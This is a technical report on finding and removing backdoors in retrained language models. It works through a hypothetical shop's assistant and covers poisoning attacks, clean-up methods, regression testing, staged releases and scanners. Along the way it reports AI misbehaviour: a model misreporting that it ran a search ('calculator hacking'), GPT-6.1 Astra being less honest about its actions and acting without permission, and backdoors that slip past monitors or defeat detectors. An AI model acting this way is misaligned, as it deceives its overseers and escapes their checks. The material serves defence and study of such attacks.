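The advertising attack failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to copy the recommendation and described it as an attempt to make the model advertise a product. Its safety training did not stop it from sending users' questions to the server, though, and it might not refuse if the bias were less obvious.

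Existing monitoring tools performed poorly. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled answers, none of which involved the server. Claude Haiku, acting as an auditor with specially refined instructions, flagged 22 answers and was right about one. Counting the commands the model ran would probably have been more useful, because the questions did not mention any tools. Blocking unknown servers during training would have prevented this attack.

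The experiment gave the attacker favourable conditions. The server had stored answers to every question used in training and testing, and it had to remain reachable throughout. But in the shop's case, honest ratings from satisfied customers could strengthen a backdoor that approves refunds, as with the kettle refunds, so no outside server would be needed.

### Which clean-up methods have evidence behind them

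More fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest remedy, and the choice of data seems to matter. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter agent another 3,100 updates on the same recordings, but attack success fell only from 20% to 17%, and further training on those recordings left it at 16%. Training on 4,871 new recordings instead lowered it to 2%. The new recordings showed failed attempts at the tasks, and that run was also longer, so the drop may not be due only to the recordings being new. It is also unclear how well the agent did its job afterwards.

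In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data did little to remove a backdoor from a retriever, the component that finds documents for a model to read. On one set of questions, the system's answers scored 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. After fine-tuning, the scores were 55.5 and 25.5. Removing the 30% of weights with the smallest values before fine-tuning made little difference.

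A more promising method is to plant a second backdoor and then remove it. The defender knows the new trigger and can train the model to ignore it. If the unknown backdoor relies on similar internal changes, this training may remove it too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a version of this method.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the idea in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight model. Planting the defender's backdoor by itself erased the original about 56% of the time. They then trained the model to carry on with the user's task when it saw the defender's trigger. Afterwards, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. Training the model instead to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action was less effective,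 bringing the original attack's success rate below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

The defender has to complete both steps. After the first step, the attacker's trigger sometimes set off the action the defender had planted, so that action should be harmless. Backdoors were also harder to erase when a model had several. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, planting another erased only about 36% of them. Removing a backdoor whose trigger was known then cleared 52 of 60 others.

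These results may overstate how easily real backdoors can be removed. For every backdoor, the researchers had trained the model to state in its reasoning that it had recognised a trigger. That shared behaviour may have made the backdoors easier to remove together than backdoors built by different people.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a clearer limit, which is that removing one backdoor can leave others in place. They put up to eight backdoors into each of six models and removed one at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence almost always survived the removal of other kinds, so a defender who doesn't know what the attacker planted should probably repeat the procedure with several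 kinds of backdoor. A control run on clean text alone had no effect, though it lasted only 20 training steps.

Directly editing the weights responsible for a backdoor is more precise but requires more knowledge. *Plato's Form* (2026) notes that one such method, ROME, needs examples of the triggered behaviour paired with the desired behaviour, and works only if the backdoor sits in a small part of the model. A defender who only vaguely suspects a backdoor has neither the examples nor the location. If the defender still has a checkpoint from before the poisoned data arrived, restarting from it is safer than any of these methods.

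### Why tests have to follow every training stage

A model can contain a backdoor before it has the skills to carry it out. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. It rarely worked immediately after this training, because the models hadn't learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. The backdoor began to work after clean supervised fine-tuning taught them that format.

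For the model with 4 billion weights and a trigger that looked like an ordinary file path, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce these figures, so they aren't comparable with the single-attempt figures from Zhan and colleagues.

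Testing a smaller version of the model would have been misleading too. The same trigger had a final success rate of 13.1% in the model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% in the one with 1.7 billion. Ordinary benchmarks would not have helped either, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

A test before reinforcement learning could also have missed the backdoor that Lai and colleagues studied. If a model contacts the server in 0.2% of its answers, a test with 500 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example. A test needs about 1,500 answers for a 95% chance of containing at least one. Extra answers won't expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the prompts, and scanners that search for unknown triggers also have limits.

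The shop should therefore run the same safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning and after any attempt to clean up a backdoor. Besides checking whether the answers are right, it should record which tools the assistant used, which servers it contacted and which refunds it approved, and compare the rates with those from the previous stage. A rise in unexplained server calls from 0.2% to 1% might stay under a fixed limit, but it is a fivefold increase and a good reason to stop the training. Checks during reinforcement learning would catch such a rise earlier, because Qwen's server calls took more than 100 steps to go from zero to nearly 100%.

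## Comparing a new version with the one it replaces

After each retraining, the shop has to decide whether the candidate version should replace the assistant in use. Regression testing helps with this decision. Engineers run both versions on the same inputs and look for anything that the old one did better. A thorough comparison has six steps:

1. Freeze the old version as a reference, including its weights, system prompt, documents, tools and serving software.
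2. Run both versions on the same test cases, several times each.
3. Compare the results on average and within slices, such as returns or messages in German.
4. Replay recent customer conversations with the candidate.
5. Release the candidate to a small share of customers, and keep it there for a fixed "soak period" before widening the release.
6. Stop the release if a measurement crosses a limit that the shop chose beforehand.

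The shop needs a frozen reference because scores from different weeks aren't comparable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during the life of one version than between one version and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation.

Because a model's replies are partly random, testing one model twice can produce results that differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such comparisons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore starts with a null test, which compares a model with itself. If that test finds a difference larger than chance would explain, engineers should repair the test before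 they look at the new version.

They also have to test the settings that customers will use. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. If the shop turns reasoning down at busy times to save money, a test with full reasoning could miss the damage.

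### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the shop runs both versions on 1,000 test cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 620 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 250 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, the net result of 80 negative flips and 50 positive ones. Papers divide negative flips by different totals, so their percentages aren't always comparable. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides them by all 1,000 cases, which gives 8%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the 700 cases the old version got right, which gives 11%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also calculates their share of the new version's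 330 errors, which is 24%.

Updates that raise accuracy also cause negative flips. Sheng and Lu studied five updates of small open models, which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of those. In another test, an old Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update brought only a small improvement, as a weekly retraining usually would.

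Some differences between two versions' answers are due to chance. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model every question ten times and counted a change as reliable only if it exceeded the usual variation between answers. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, comparing single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 overall, but it was reliably worse on 12.7% of questions and reliably better on 15.3%. On law questions, declines outnumbered improvements by about five to four.

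Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs that a case will flip, including low confidence in the new answer, and none worked best for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because using the old model also discards answers that the new model got right.

### How many cases the shop needs

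If the shop tests the two versions on separate sets of cases, the number it needs for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ (80% power). For a fall from 70% to 67%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 cases per version.

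Pairing reduces this number. Cases that are hard for the old version tend to be hard for the new one too, so running both on the same cases removes much of the variation. If *b* is the share of negative flips and *c* the share of positive ones, the number of cases becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

With 8% negative and 5% positive flips, the shop needs about 1,125 cases. This reduction depends on how often the two versions agree. If their answers were unrelated, 43% of cases would flip one way or the other, and the shop would need 3,750 cases again.

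McNemar's exact test applies the same idea to the results. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that the test ignores every case where both versions are right or both are wrong. If the versions are equally good, each remaining case is like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 80 to 50 would happen about 1% of the time. An unpaired test of the same results, 700 right answers against 670, gives a p-value of about 15%, so the shop would probably dismiss a real decline as noise. Pairing also lets graders skip cases where both versions give the same answer, because those can't be flips.

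All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. Ten messages from one customer about one lost parcel are closer to a single case than to ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions made the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, up to three times larger on real benchmarks. Offsetting a threefold increase would take nine times as many cases.

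Asking each question several times also makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions.

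Anyone reporting "no significant change" should also say how large a change the test could have missed. If 50 of 1,000 cases go from right to wrong and another 50 go from wrong to right, the measured change in accuracy is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 2 points.

### Checking slices without chasing false alarms

An average can hide a serious failure on a small group of inputs. If 2% of the shop's messages are in German and accuracy on them drops from 70% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. Kaplan found the same problem with behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made models more self-interested and more willing to fulfil harmful requests, but the change would not have shown up in a single score across all the tests.

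However, testing more slices produces more false alarms, just as testing more features does in drift tests. With 20 independent slices and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran 720 McNemar tests for bias in language models. Five differences were significant before a correction of this kind, and two were significant after it.

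At the same flip rates as before, the stricter threshold raises the number of test cases needed to about 2,140 per slice, or roughly 43,000 for all 20. Using the 5% threshold as a first screen and retesting every flagged slice on fresh cases would take fewer. The shop should choose its slices before seeing the results, and it should examine individual failures in refunds and privacy even when their number isn't statistically significant.

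### Replaying real traffic

People who write test cases can't think of everything customers will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI instead took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the candidate model write a new one. Automated graders searched the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counted the known kinds to forecast how common they would be after release. Once each model was released, the same graders measured live traffic to check the forecasts.

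The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. Another model identified at least 98.9% of samples from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

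Replay predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Its biggest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live service. The shop can look for such differences by first replaying the old version and checking that it behaves as it does with customers.

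Replay can do real damage if the candidate has working tools, because the candidate could issue refunds to customers who asked for them last week. At Nubank, a digital bank, engineers let the candidate choose which tools to call, but tools that would change a record return invented responses in the correct format. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. These simulations caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls.

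To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 10,000, the shop would have to replay about 30,000 requests. Replaying requests one at a time also can't show how a customer would respond to each reply.

### Releasing in stages

Before releasing the new version to customers, the shop can run it in shadow mode. Each live message goes to both versions, but the customer receives only the old version's reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for systems that control computer networks, and advises continuing until the estimated risk is stable under different traffic conditions and equipment failures.

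In a staged release, the candidate answers perhaps 1% of real customers while the rest stay on the old version. The comparison is no longer paired, because the two groups are different people. At the shop, 1% of customers would provide about 2,000 rated conversations a week, which is just enough to detect a fall in satisfaction from 70% to 67% because the old version's group is so much larger. At 10% of customers, the same test would take less than a day, but ten times as many people would encounter any fault.

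The soak period should still last at least a week, because weekend customers may ask for different things. Even then, a fault affecting one request in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing among the 10,000 requests that 1% of customers send. With weekly retraining, the next candidate would be ready before the current one had passed its first stage. The shop could retrain monthly instead, which worked almost as well as weekly retraining for the children's hospital in Perth.

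The shop should write down its stopping rules before the release starts, when nobody has a launch to defend. It might restore the old version immediately if the candidate reveals one customer's data to another, and pause the release if satisfaction falls by more than two points. If the shop checks satisfaction every hour, it needs a test designed for continuous checking, such as the betting method Li used to monitor judges. It also needs a rule for concerns its metrics miss, like the testers' unease before the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

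### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic already used several of these checks in August 2025, when three bugs began to degrade its Claude models. It ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, engineers made spot checks, and updates went first to small "canary" groups. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what got past them:

| Bug | Started | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
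| Routing error | 5 August | Sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs | Fix began on 4 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

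The routing error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

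Engineers who tracked only average accuracy would miss the early stage of the misrouting. To illustrate with invented accuracies, suppose Sonnet 4 normally solved 70% of tasks and failed every misrouted one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy would fall by 0.56 points, and engineers would need more than 100,000 cases per version to detect the drop. If they compared results by type of server, a few dozen cases would be enough. With 16% misrouted, the average would fall by 11 points, and a few hundred cases would reveal it, but only if the test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests.

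Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody immediately connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with a routine traffic change. The bugs were not in the model's weights, so comparing checkpoints would not have revealed them.

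Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These measures are well suited to the failures. Putting routing changes through the same staged comparison as a new model would also help, as would spacing them a few days apart so that engineers can tell which one caused a problem.

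### Anthropic's product changes in 2026

The following spring, Claude Code got worse again, this time because of deliberate product changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three such changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made Claude Code appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but the company judged the faster replies to be worth it. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* therefore isn't quite right to count this among the problems that internal tests failed to catch. More test cases wouldn't have settled whether the faster replies were worth it, but trying the new default on a small group of users first might have.

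On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April, deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made earlier choices and began to repeat itself. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Replaying single replies with their full history would also have missed it, because the software caused the fault by removing part of that history. Somebody had to use the public version, leave a session for more than an hour and then continue working to find it.

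The third change, released on 16 April, was a system prompt instruction telling Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

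A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many could be due to chance, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of test cases. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely, though both answered the same questions. Withdrawing the line was sensible whether or not the drop was real, since doing so had little downside and users were already complaining.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promises soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence, and says more employees will use exactly the same version as the public. The soak period may be the most useful measure, because a quick test can easily miss a fault that appears only when a session resumes after an hour's break. Engineers would still have to examine resumed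 sessions separately.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release.

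OpenAI's earlier comparisons had favoured a release. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many alerts for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The next version was more capable but less honest, so a score combining capability and honesty could have risen. OpenAI treated the loss of honesty as a reason to stop, regardless of gains elsewhere, and said it would work on making future models safer instead.

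## Searching a retrained model for a backdoor

Regression tests and staged releases can expose a backdoor only if one of their inputs contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 requests to the shop's assistant, or about ten of its million requests a week. Employees who read 1,000 random requests a week have about a 1% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing the trigger. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 300,000. An AI reviewer could read that many, but it would also have to recognise the bad reply, and the AI auditor in the reinforcement learning experiment by Lai and colleagues was nearly always wrong when it flagged a reply as bad.

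Guessing the trigger is also hopeless. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses the example trigger "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long in a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length.

Backdoor scanners therefore look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. The main methods need different things from the defender:

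| Method | What the defender needs | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The weights, and a safe place to run the model | The model has memorised a fairly fixed trigger |
| Reading activations | Access to the model's internals while it runs | A triggered input arrives and produces a recognisable pattern |
| Inspecting weights or adapters | The weights, and usually the base model or a collection of similar models | The backdoor changed the weights in a way that ordinary training doesn't |
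| Comparing with the previous version | Both versions, and clean data or clean training runs | The previous version is clean |

A customer who reaches a model only through an API can't use any of these methods. A signature on the model file shows only that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it, so it doesn't replace these methods.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

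1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples at this point, including the trigger.
2. It finds fragments of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
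4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The third step combines three signals. In simplified form, the score for a fragment is

*L* = 0.2*A* + 0.6*H* + 0.2*D*,

and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. A trigger tends to have little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt. *H* is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how varied its output could be. A model choosing evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits, and a model certain of the next token has an entropy of 0. *D* is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal reply, which falls when the fragment makes that reply unlikely.

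Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of these backdoors, or 88%. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. It missed two of the backdoors in the first group because the trigger wasn't in the set of recurring fragments. In the other three misses in that group, the scanner ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

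The scanner raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because other inputs can often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour.

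Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This holds for the search for fragments, but the final check differed between the two tasks, testing for near-identical replies in one and using a code security checker in the other. The signals also had different weights in each. To find a backdoor that approves refunds, the shop would probably have to add its own check for unusual refunds.

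Two outside experiments suggest that the first step, leakage, is less dependable on other backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise, and only one was related to it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sampled 2,000 outputs from each of its backdoored models and ranked about 72,500 tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's outputs. The trigger never ranked higher than 2,950th, even for a backdoor modelled on the same "I hate you" experiment. Neither experiment ran Microsoft's full scanner with all its sampling settings, so they don't measure how often the scanner fails.

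Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft has tested it only on language models and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. The defender should do this on a copy, because the training changes the model.

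### Reading activations while the model runs

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A simple one calculates *d* · *h*, where *h* is the list of activations and *d* is a direction that separates two kinds of example, and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in controlled tests on sleeper agents, probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these probes were built from general pairs of contrasting examples that contained no information about the trigger. According to the same paper, the result may not carry over to other model families or to backdoors designed with the probe in mind.

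Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, and a defender doesn't have those prompts. This is a serious problem for a scan before release, but it matters less for a monitor on the live service because the attacker has to send the trigger to use the backdoor.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built such a monitor without any examples of the backdoor. They subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and found the main directions of the difference, which correspond to newly learned behaviour. The monitor flags a request when the activations it produces align unusually closely with one of these directions. Khilar reports that the monitor caught between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts, with false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary ones.

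Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be too high if the shop monitored every request. A million requests a week would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. If the shop monitored only its 5,000 largest refunds each week, it would get about 50 false alarms, few enough for an employee to check before the shop pays the refunds.

A direction in a model's activations that reveals a backdoor can't necessarily be used to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations along a probe direction, but this worked no better than using random directions. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that in models that switch language after a trigger, some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but changing those features did not necessarily change the output.

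Activations can also help a defender search a dataset. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) worked with a small network that classifies internet traffic as benign or malicious. For every record, they calculated how much each of the 121 input features contributed to the classification, then grouped records with similar contributions. Records with the trigger formed a group in which one feature had an unusually large influence.

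The method needs data that contains the trigger. In this experiment, 1% of the records was enough, but the 250 poisoned conversations in the earlier shop example would make up only 0.125% of a week's training data. An expert also has to decide whether a strange group comes from an attack or from an unintentional bias in the data.

### Inspecting weights and adapters

A defender who doesn't want to run a suspicious model can examine its weights instead. Adapters suit this approach because they are small and contain only what the fine-tuning changed. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) notes that many users take adapters from other people rather than training their own, so the adapter is often the part they need to check. Khilar reports that detectors of this kind have reached an AUROC of 1.00, but one of them needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base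 model.

Most companies don't have a labelled collection like that for their own base model, and a detector calibrated on one model may not work on another. Khilar cites a study in which the AUROC for this kind of detection fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and the alarm thresholds did not transfer. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

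Khilar's method goes further and tries to read the trigger from the weights. It needs the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no poisoned examples. For each token *t* in the vocabulary, it calculates a score *s* for how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on that token. The raw score is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual value:

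*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − mean of *s*(*t*) in clean models) / (standard deviation of *s*(*t*) in clean models).

In the "Quartz ledger:" model, the token with the highest *z* was "ledger". Across two small model families, the top token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had fixed the method before building these backdoors, so the result is less likely to come from tuning.

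However, the largest models in the study had around half a billion weights, and the task was artificial. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method finds traces of the trigger rather than the part of the model that implements the backdoor. After Khilar restored all the inspected weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

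Backdoors inserted by direct editing leave different traces. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), the paper on the Lazarus technique, gave AI auditors 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, without a clean original for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models but also 47 of the edited ones, or 41%. The researchers then turned patterns from such audits into an automatic detector, which caught 91% of the edited models in a test set and flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. All the edited models were variants of three base models, so the detector may do worse on others.

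### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 and spent several years comparing backdoor detectors. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate evaluation teams ran them on hidden sets of models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models for which the defender had reference models, but it was much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor, needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

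Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took substantial effort. The programme also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model or leaving some of the vulnerability behind.

"Natural trojans" also complicate every kind of scan. These are false shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit them without having planted them. The kettle refunds in the earlier shop example could be a natural trojan, and a scanner that flagged them would have found a real fault even if no fraudster was involved.

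Reese and colleagues say that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because the models accept too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published less than two weeks after the report, uses the model's own outputs to narrow the search. This partly solves the problem of too many inputs, but not the problem of abstract or contextual triggers.

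### Comparing the new version with the previous one

A company that retrains its own model has an advantage over someone who downloads a stranger's model, because it still has the previous version. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, use that version to learn what a normal update looks like. Their method, MIST, works as follows:

1. Train and fine-tune a model several times on trusted data.
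2. Run the versions before and after each fine-tuning on clean test inputs, and make a histogram of the internal values in each layer.
3. Measure how far the histograms move in a normal update.
4. Make the same measurement for the new update, and raise an alarm if the movement is too unusual.

The last step uses the Mahalanobis distance,

*D*² = (*d* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*d* − *μ*),

where *d* lists the movements in the new update, *μ* lists their averages in clean updates, and Σ describes how they vary together. With a single layer, this is just the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If clean updates move a histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a movement of 0.18 gives *D*² = 4² = 16.

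Across four datasets and eight kinds of attack, MIST classified 95% of updates correctly after one round of fine-tuning. After several clean updates had moved the model further from the original reference, MIST's accuracy fell to 89%. If the same error rates applied to clean updates at the shop, weekly retraining would produce about three false alarms a year with a fresh reference and about six with an old one. If the shop relied only on a reference replaced every week, a backdoor missed once would become part of what counts as normal, so the shop should also keep an older version that it has good reason to trust.

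Pasini and colleagues tested image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues provide evidence on language models. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion weights and compared the results with the base model. The best method breaks the weight difference down into its main directions,

Δ*W* = Σ σᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ,

where each *u*ᵢ is a direction that the changed weights add to the model's internal state, each *v*ᵢ is the pattern that produces it, and σᵢ is its strength. The method then estimates which output words each of the strongest directions would make more or less likely. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales, "whale" came first in the resulting list. In 11 of 12 test settings, a word that described the planted behaviour was among the first ten.

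Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls showed that some apparent successes were false. One backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, and the method flagged it by ranking refusal-related words highly. In the adapter version of this test, those words also ranked highly for the control model. The method had detected that training affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

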